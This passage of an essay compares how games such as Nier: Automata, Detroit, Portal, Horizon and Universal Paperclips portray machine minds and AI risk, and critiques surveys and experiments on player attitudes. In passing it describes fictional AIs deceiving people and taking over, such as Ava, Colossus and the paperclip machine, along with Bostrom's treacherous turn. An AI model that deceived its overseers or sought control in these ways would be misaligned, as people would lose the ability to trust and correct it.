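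9S insists throughout that machines don't have feelings and only imitate human speech, though he is an android whose own mind runs on a machine's core. Players may have believed him on the first run because it made the fighting easier. They learn about their targets late, as with the geth, but here they also have to repeat many of the same battles with that knowledge.

### Giving up the save

Two small floating robots called pods accompany 2B and 9S. They speak in a flat, official manner and announce each report or proposal before making it. By the end, 2B, 9S and A2 may all be dead, and the pods have orders to delete what remains of YoRHa's data. One pod refuses, and the player then has to fight through the closing credits by shooting at the developers' names, which fire back.

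Winning alone is almost impossible. After several defeats, the player sees messages of encouragement from other players, then an offer of help. If the player accepts, other ships surround the player's ship and absorb the hits. Each time one of them disappears, the game displays a message that its owner's data has been lost.

Winning brings the androids back, without any promise that things will go better for them. A pod then asks whether the player would like to help a stranger in the same way. Doing so deletes all the player's saved games, including every weapon and unlocked chapter. The stranger may be someone the player dislikes, and will probably never thank them. Players who agree watch the menus empty page by page. Yeung sees this ending as a step towards responsibility.

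*Detroit* has a smaller version of this. An android named Chloe greets players on the main menu and chats with them between sessions. After they finish the story, she asks to leave. Players who let her go find the menu empty the next time they start the game. A later update let them order a replacement, which weakened the effect of losing her.

Both requests test what players care about better than most choices in the two stories do, because players who agree give up something outside the fiction. A deleted save is still hard to interpret, because the player in *Nier* gives up hours of work to help another human being, and the androids gain nothing.

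### Two ideas of a person

In *Detroit*, androids become people when they feel something strongly enough to disobey, which makes it hard to say whether the others are people. Markus can turn androids into deviants with a touch, and later from a distance. He is either creating people or, if the androids already were people, changing their minds without asking, as Shepard could do to the heretic geth.

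*Nier*'s androids and machines have feelings long before anyone rebels, and rebellion doesn't help them much because their makers are already dead. They lack a reason to go on, and the machines that do best, such as Pascal for a time, work one out for themselves. The pods do the same when they refuse to delete the androids' data.

This account of machines is more interesting because it includes minds that nobody is oppressing, but it is less useful for deciding who has rights. The machine cult is murderous even though it has a purpose, and a person who has no idea what to do with their life is still a person. *Detroit*'s emphasis on feeling is a better guide to rights, since a being that can suffer has a claim on others whether or not it has found a purpose.

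### Do players change their minds?

*From Pixels to Principles* (Boch, 2025) includes two experiments that tested what people thought of androids after playing as Kara. In one, 35 students in Ireland answered questions before and after playing. Eighteen played a chapter that deals with machine consciousness, and the other 17 played a different one. The table gives average answers, where 0 means no, 1 means don't know and 2 means yes.

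| Question | Consciousness chapter | Different chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Would you let an android look after your children? | 0.78, then 1.39 | 0.29, then 0.82 |
| Could machines become conscious one day? | 1.00, then 1.22 | About 1.12, then 1.35 |

The paper reports a significant rise in scores on consciousness only for the group that played the relevant chapter. But the figures in the bottom right of the table, which are implied by the averages for all 35 students, show that the other group's scores changed just as much, so the chapter made no visible difference. Since everyone played as Kara, the experiment also can't separate the effect of playing from that of answering the same questions twice. Answers about surgery by machines, relationships with androids and the threat from technology didn't change significantly.

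The questions came from a survey that Chloe offers players in the game. CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future* reported some early answers, which at that point came only from the media and influencers.

In the other experiment, 50 people in England played either the chapter in which Kara rescues Alice from Todd or a calmer one. Those who played the rescue felt closer to Kara and were more open to androids as companions or romantic partners. The two groups didn't differ on how androids should be treated or how much autonomy they should have, the questions closest to robot rights. The design is also seriously flawed because Boch and colleagues put the people who knew the game best in the rescue group, so some of the difference may come from fans already liking androids.

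Afterwards, everyone met an android in virtual reality that asked them about a shipwreck. Players of the rescue chapter were more likely than the others to say that an android is guilty of a crime if it pushes a drowning man back into the water, but they were no more likely to blame a man who did the same to an android.

*Detroit Become Human as Philosophy*, a book chapter, discusses moral agency (roughly, being responsible for what one does) and moral patiency (being someone others can wrong). If the shipwreck answers are reliable, playing as Kara made androids seem more like agents but no more like possible victims. A story about android rights is meant to do nearly the opposite. This result comes from one small study, though, and neither experiment tested whether any change lasted.

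### Sympathy for a face

A sceptic could say that these games train people to sympathise with whatever looks human. Kara is a beautiful woman with a frightened child, and players would probably feel for her even if CyberLife were right that androids feel nothing. A real company could use the same reaction to make people trust a product or feel guilty about switching it off. A machine that really suffered but didn't look human might get no sympathy.

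There is no good answer to this objection in the case of *Detroit*, because its androids were designed to pass for people. The A.V. Club's *Detroit, Westworld, and moving androids beyond human* prefers the television series *Westworld*, which treats its androids as deeply human but also, because they are computers, "fundamentally alien". Boch's experiment also lends the objection a little support. The android in virtual reality looked more mechanical than Kara, and people who had just rescued Alice didn't stand closer to it or trust it with significantly more money than the other participants did.

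*Nier* does better than *Detroit* at making players care about machines that don't look human. Most of its machines look like dented tin barrels with round heads, and many players have grieved for one of them, Pascal. But he earns their sympathy by talking gently and looking after children, so they are still responding to signs of humanity, in his behaviour rather than his face. The pods, which players use as guns for most of the game, have even fewer human traits. They are floating boxes with no faces and hardly any tone of voice.

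## How play changes the picture of machine risk compared with film and novels

Films and novels had rogue machines long before games did, and games have borrowed from them freely, as with SHODAN's failing voice, which comes from HAL 9000. But a film continues whatever its audience does, while most games don't progress until the player acts. This affects whose side players take, whom they blame, how strong the machine seems, how they learn what happened and how they experience time.

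### Five comparisons

In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer named Caleb spends a week testing Ava, a robot whose inventor keeps her locked up. The audience mostly sees Ava as Caleb does and shares his wish to free her. They learn how little he mattered to her only when she escapes and leaves him trapped. This makes the film better than the game *Universal Paperclips* at showing what it is like to trust the wrong machine. The game is better at showing why a machine might want that trust, because players pursue the machine's goal from the first click and have been working towards it for hours by the time it betrays anyone.

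Games can also make the player share the blame. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), an engineer named Miles Dyson learns that his research will lead to Skynet, a defence computer that starts a nuclear war. Viewers can pity or condemn him, but they had no part in his work. *System Shock* makes the player character responsible, although in the 1994 game the fatal hack happens in the opening film, before the player can do anything. The HypnoDrones in *Universal Paperclips* are a clearer case, because the player has to click to release them, although the only alternative is to stop playing.

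In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American defence computer joins up with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world, and the scientists who plot against it fail. Jones could end the novel this way because readers reach the last page whoever wins, whereas players of *Portal* see the ending only if they beat GLaDOS. A long game in which the player fights the machine and always loses would be much harder to sell, but a designer who wants the machines to win can put their victory in the past, as in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, or let the player be the machine.

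*Horizon* also shows how games handle the past. Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) consists of records from a war with robots, which a soldier compiles, orders and comments on after the war ends, so readers know from the start that humanity survived. *Horizon*'s recordings are scattered around ruins, and players have to correct the wrong ideas they had before finding them. This is closer to how an investigator would learn about a real disaster, but players who miss a room with recordings end up knowing less about what happened than the novel's readers do.

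*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) skips millions of years in one cut, from a bone that an ape has thrown into the air to a spacecraft. *Universal Paperclips* instead makes players wait while the numbers barely move, so they notice when growth speeds up. Many other games pause the danger while the player does other things. In *Horizon*, HADES is close to waking the swarm, but the player can hunt for another twenty hours before stopping it.

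### Dying and trying again

Suppose a fight kills the player nine times out of ten. Over 20 attempts, the player has about an 88 per cent chance of winning at least once, even without getting better, and most players do get better. The story then leaves out the failures. In Portal, a player may burn in GLaDOS's fire pit three times, but in the story Chell escapes it on her first attempt.

Retrying also weakens deception. A player who burns to death after riding a platform into a fire restarts a few moments earlier, knowing where the platform is going. In Bostrom's treacherous turn, people could not retry, because the first failure anyone noticed might leave them no chance to recover.

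For smaller dangers, retrying in a game is much like how engineers make machines safer. They test a system, watch it fail and fix it. Retrying misleads players only about failures that nobody can survive or reverse, which are the ones Bostrom worries about most.

Replaying can change a moral choice too. Van ’t Riet, Meeuwes and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game*, studied *Against All Odds*, a browser game about fleeing a dictatorship. The player must decide whether to sign statements supporting the regime and whether to stay with an injured friend on a mountain path. Refusing to sign, or staying with the friend, leads to prison or death, and the player has to repeat the level. After one failure the player knows which answer the game requires, so there is no longer much of a dilemma.

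Some designers have tried to make losses last. *Detroit* carries on if a main character dies, although players can go back and replay the chapter. *Nier: Automata* asks players to give up their saved games. Repetition doesn't always make a threat feel smaller. Emily Short took GLaDOS's speeches more seriously after hearing them about ten times.

### Deadly in the story, easy to shoot

The best study of how players treat dangerous machines is about military games. In *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?*, Franco and Qiao-Franco (2025) summarise their research from the journal *Security Dialogue*. They studied 19 games for six months, mainly by watching hours of YouTube videos of people playing and commenting. They also read fan wikis, Reddit forums, developers' press releases and the gaming press.

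AI weapons have become more common in such games since the 2010s. In *Ghost Recon: Future Soldier*, robots resembling Boston Dynamics' four-legged BigDog stalk an Arctic battlefield. In *Call of Duty: Advanced Warfare*, drone swarms attack Seoul in 2054. The stories present these weapons as threats to humanity's existence, and the developers intended them as warnings.

Franco and Qiao-Franco found that many players first learn from games how armies might use AI. Some of these players realise that AI weapons could make future wars deadlier, including wars that might reach their own homes. The researchers think that people could use the games' portrayals of these weapons to argue for or against regulating them.

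The player usually controls a human soldier, and a weapon that aimed instantly and never missed would kill that soldier before the player could respond. Few people would enjoy this, so developers make the machines weaker. Players become good at destroying large numbers of drones, tanks and robots, which weakens the story's message that these machines are lethal. The researchers suspect that other popular forms have similar limits, and ask whether a film needs a happy ending to be widely influential.

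This is convincing evidence of what developers do and what happens on screen, but weaker evidence of what players believe. People who post videos of themselves playing are unlikely to be typical, and they are performing for an audience. The method can show that many people first encountered AI weapons in a game, but not what share of players did. The researchers also didn't question players before and after playing, so they can't rule out that someone who shoots fifty drones in an evening still thinks a real one would kill them.

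The study also covers only military games, but the same pressure affects other action games. Aloy can defeat Faro's robots one at a time, though in the backstory they wiped out every army on Earth.

### Surveys of AI in fiction and in life

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, asking about films and games together. They chose a sample that matched the population fairly well in age, education and gender.

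The researchers had first held focus groups with staff and with film and computer science students at the University of Texas at Austin. Participants watched clips from works including *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Portal*. They later watched clips from the game *Halo: Combat Evolved* and the film *Her* to start a discussion of romance with AI. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and expected an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world by accident while optimising some product, which is close to the paperclip maximizer.

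In the survey, 31 per cent of those who rated *Portal* called its portrayal of AI positive and 15 per cent called it negative, though GLaDOS spends much of the game trying to kill the player. *Mass Effect* had similar ratings, at 29 and 13 per cent, while the *Terminator* films were at 16 and 35 per cent. This could mean that games make hostile machines more likeable, since GLaDOS is funny and *Mass Effect* has friendly AIs as well as Reapers. But Nader and colleagues don't say how many people rated each title or how well they knew it. There was no clear gap between the media on realism, with *Portal* scoring about the same as *Terminator* and *Mass Effect* about the same as *2001*.

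The researchers then compared people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically with people who thought it doesn't. The percentages here follow from the counts they published:

| View of AI | Think fiction is realistic | Think fiction is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with one | 42% | 15% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
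| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I am optimistic about AI's future | 83% | 64% |

People who found fiction realistic were more likely than the others to expect robot partners or an apocalypse, and less likely to expect job losses or surveillance. Even so, more than twice as many of them chose job losses as chose an apocalypse, though the paper's summary is easy to misread to mean the opposite.

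The result for robot partners is strong, but the one for apocalypse is not. With groups of this size, a gap as large as the one between 24 and 19 per cent would arise by chance about one time in five. The paper reports a much smaller probability, perhaps because its test also included people with no opinion on whether fiction was realistic.

None of this shows that fiction caused anyone's beliefs. The survey collected all its answers at once, so people who already liked the idea of a robot partner may have judged *Her* realistic for that reason. Enthusiasm for technology could also explain both opinions. If fiction were a strong influence, people who said they learned about AI from entertainment should have been more likely to expect a takeover, and they weren't. The main comparison also groups games with film and television, so it can't show what playing adds.

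Newer surveys don't fill this gap. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found in a national US panel that people who watched more science fiction tended to be more favourable to AI, but they didn't ask about playing games. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, much as in their 2022 survey, but their results don't show where those views come from.

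Interviews give a better idea of how people use fiction when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty mentioned science fiction, usually films, without being asked, and many thought first of *Terminator*. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Games came up in only a few interviews, where students used them to imagine a good future rather than a bad one.

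The press has helped keep *Terminator* in people's minds. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on threats from technology, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first every article about her group's work on AI "had a Terminator in it". A game such as *Universal Paperclips*, which looks like a spreadsheet, would have trouble competing with a film that people recall from a single picture of a metal skull.

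Most of the students in Budapest didn't expect the films to come true. They typically saw some truth in them but put the worst dangers 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. So films can make a danger seem remote even when the machine on screen is unbeatable, and adding unbeatable enemies to games, which mostly lack them, wouldn't necessarily make players more worried.

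Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who had read warnings of AI catastrophe remained just as aware of present harms, according to the University of Zurich. They were testing an idea similar to one that the survey by Nader and colleagues might also seem to support, that stories of apocalypse distract people from nearer problems such as surveillance.

### Playing compared with watching and reading

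A few experiments compare playing a story with watching or reading it. None of them is about AI, but they test whether taking part changes what people think.

Roussos and Dovidio (2016), in *Playing below the poverty line*, used *SPENT*, an online game in which the player is an unemployed single parent who has $1,000 and must get through a month. The player may have to choose, for example, between repairing a car and taking a bus that makes them late for work. In the first experiment, 227 people either played *SPENT*, watched a recording of someone else playing it, or played an unrelated game about natural disasters. Afterwards they answered questions. The averages below allow for differences in age, gender, income and politics:

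| Measure | Unrelated game | Played *SPENT* | Watched *SPENT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in control of what happened (1–6) | not asked | 3.42 | 2.53 |
| Felt sympathy (1–5) | 2.48 | 2.98 | 3.49 |
| Believed that poverty is controllable (1–6) | 3.21 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| Felt warmly towards poor people (1–50) | 32.40 | 34.34 | 36.43 |
| Supported policies against poverty (1–6) | 4.18 | 4.44 | 4.72 |

Playing increased sympathy, but it didn't clearly change attitudes to poor people or support for policies to help them, as watching did. Roussos and Dovidio had suspected that players would come to see poverty as something a person can control, because the outcome of a game depends on the player's decisions. The first experiment didn't support this. In the second, people who started with less faith that society rewards merit were more inclined after playing to think that poor people control their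 situation, and felt less warmly towards them.

If something similar happens with machines, beating GLaDOS could leave players more confident that people can control a dangerous AI. This guess is plausible but unreliable, because the effect on beliefs appeared in only one of the two experiments, and only for some people.

Van ’t Riet and colleagues also found little advantage in playing. They first divided 131 students into groups that played *Against All Odds*, watched part of a television programme about refugees, read a newspaper interview with two refugees, or did none of these. On a seven-point scale of willingness to help refugees, the players averaged 5.13, the viewers 5.35, the readers 5.19 and the control group 4.94. The researchers didn't consider these differences substantial. The players were also less absorbed than the viewers or readers.

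The television programme and the newspaper featured real refugees, which may have given them an advantage. So in a second experiment, with 94 students, the readers got a written account of events in the game. They scored 5.51 for absorption and the players 4.00, and again willingness to help hardly differed. In the third experiment, 161 Dutch secondary school pupils either played the game or watched an edited recording of it. Playing gave them a much stronger sense of being inside the character, but didn't make them substantially more willing to help.

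One reason for the low absorption may be that *Against All Odds* is a simple browser game. Participants played it for about 15 minutes and had to keep retrying until they finished four levels. A good game that people choose to play for thirty hours could be much more absorbing. Games also did better in earlier research. Van 't Riet and colleagues report that people who played *Darfur is Dying*, a game about war and famine in Sudan, were more willing to help than people who read about the crisis or watched the game. In a later study by other researchers, however, readers identified with the people of Darfur more than players did.

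Playing seems to have a clearer effect on behaviour. *Does the Story Matter?* (2025) sums up research on the "mimesis effect", players' tendency to act in keeping with the role a game gives them. Someone playing a hero tends to help people in the game, and someone playing a villain tends to harm them. An experiment described on the website RPG Research found that this can continue for a while after the game. People who had played as Superman poured a stranger nearly twice as much chocolate as chilli sauce, while people who had played as the Harry Potter villain Voldemort did the reverse. A second experiment, with 125 students, found a stronger effect from playing than from watching. How much the players identified with the character made little difference.

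This fits *Universal Paperclips*, where players pursue the machine's goal without having to like the machine. It is also a reason to be cautious about Schmalzer's argument that player and computer come to think alike, because people can act out a role well without understanding the character.

### Games made to teach about AI

Researchers have also begun to make games about the problems of existing AI. In *Exploring algorithmic bias through games*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Li (2025) tested *Echoes of Algorithm*, a game in which the player is a journalist investigating discrimination in hiring. A program can learn to discriminate from past decisions. Amazon's system for screening job applications, for instance, marked down CVs containing the word "women" because it had learned from ten years in which the company hired mostly men.

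Forty-two students answered questions before and after playing. Their knowledge of bias improved, and they became more alert to unfairness in such systems. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice, and an article on the same case might have taught them as much. Li also reports that the students were more willing to challenge a biased decision, but they answered those questions only after the game, so there is no earlier score to compare.

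Mott, Higger and colleagues (2024) took a more open approach in *Degrees of Freedom*, a multiplayer storytelling game about social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Players discuss which values a robot's design reflects, what could go wrong, and how the robot would fit into their own lives. In playtests, the game encouraged critical thinking about which roles robots should have in a community. Working together probably helps because players have to give one another reasons, whereas someone playing *Portal* alone only has to find the exit. The researchers do not appear to have compared the game with an ordinary discussion, so it is unclear how much the game itself contributes.

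Science fiction games such as *Deus Ex* can raise some of these subjects too. *Are You Being Played?* (2025), an article in *Games and Culture*, presents such games as a way to examine privacy, surveillance and algorithmic control. These subjects are closer to the worries that were less common among people who found fiction realistic in the survey by Nader and colleagues, so fiction doesn't have to focus people's attention on romance with robots and the end of the world.

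### Understanding a machine and beating it

People commonly make two claims about how games affect ideas of machine risk. The hopeful one is that playing helps people better understand why a machine might be dangerous. The other is that playing makes dangerous machines look beatable.

The case that games convey machine motives better than films or novels is strongest when the player is the machine. In *Universal Paperclips*, players work out for themselves that they need more wire, processors and trust, and so arrive at some of Bostrom's instrumental goals. A film character could explain this, but the audience wouldn't have to do the planning. When players fight the machine instead, they learn its motives mostly from speeches and recordings, so playing adds less. No experiment seems to have measured whether players understand machine motives better than readers do, and the refugee studies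 are a reason not to assume it.

There is much better evidence that games make machines look beatable than that players carry this confidence into real life. Franco and Qiao-Franco saw developers weaken AI weapons to make them fun, and players can retry until they outlast almost any opponent. *SPENT* gives some reason to think the confidence might carry over, but people who win many races in a driving game don't usually conclude that real crashes are harmless.

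Both claims can be true of the same player, because a machine's goals are a separate matter from how hard it is to stop. Someone who finishes *Horizon* may understand why it is dangerous to build a robot that eats plants and copies itself, and still feel that a skilled archer could stop it. *Universal Paperclips* avoids making the machine look weak, but the machine's human supervisors never try to stop it.

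Games could also mislead people into thinking that understanding a machine is enough to beat it. Players work out what an enemy does and use this against it, as they do when they send GLaDOS's rockets back at her. This nearly always works because designers give the enemy a weakness and make sure players can find it. A real machine might have no weakness that people could find in time, even if they knew its goal exactly.

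An experiment could separate the two effects by using two versions of one game, identical except that players can defeat the machine in only one of them. A different group would play each version, and a third group could read the story. Afterwards, the researchers would ask everyone why the machine acted as it did and whether people could stop a real one.
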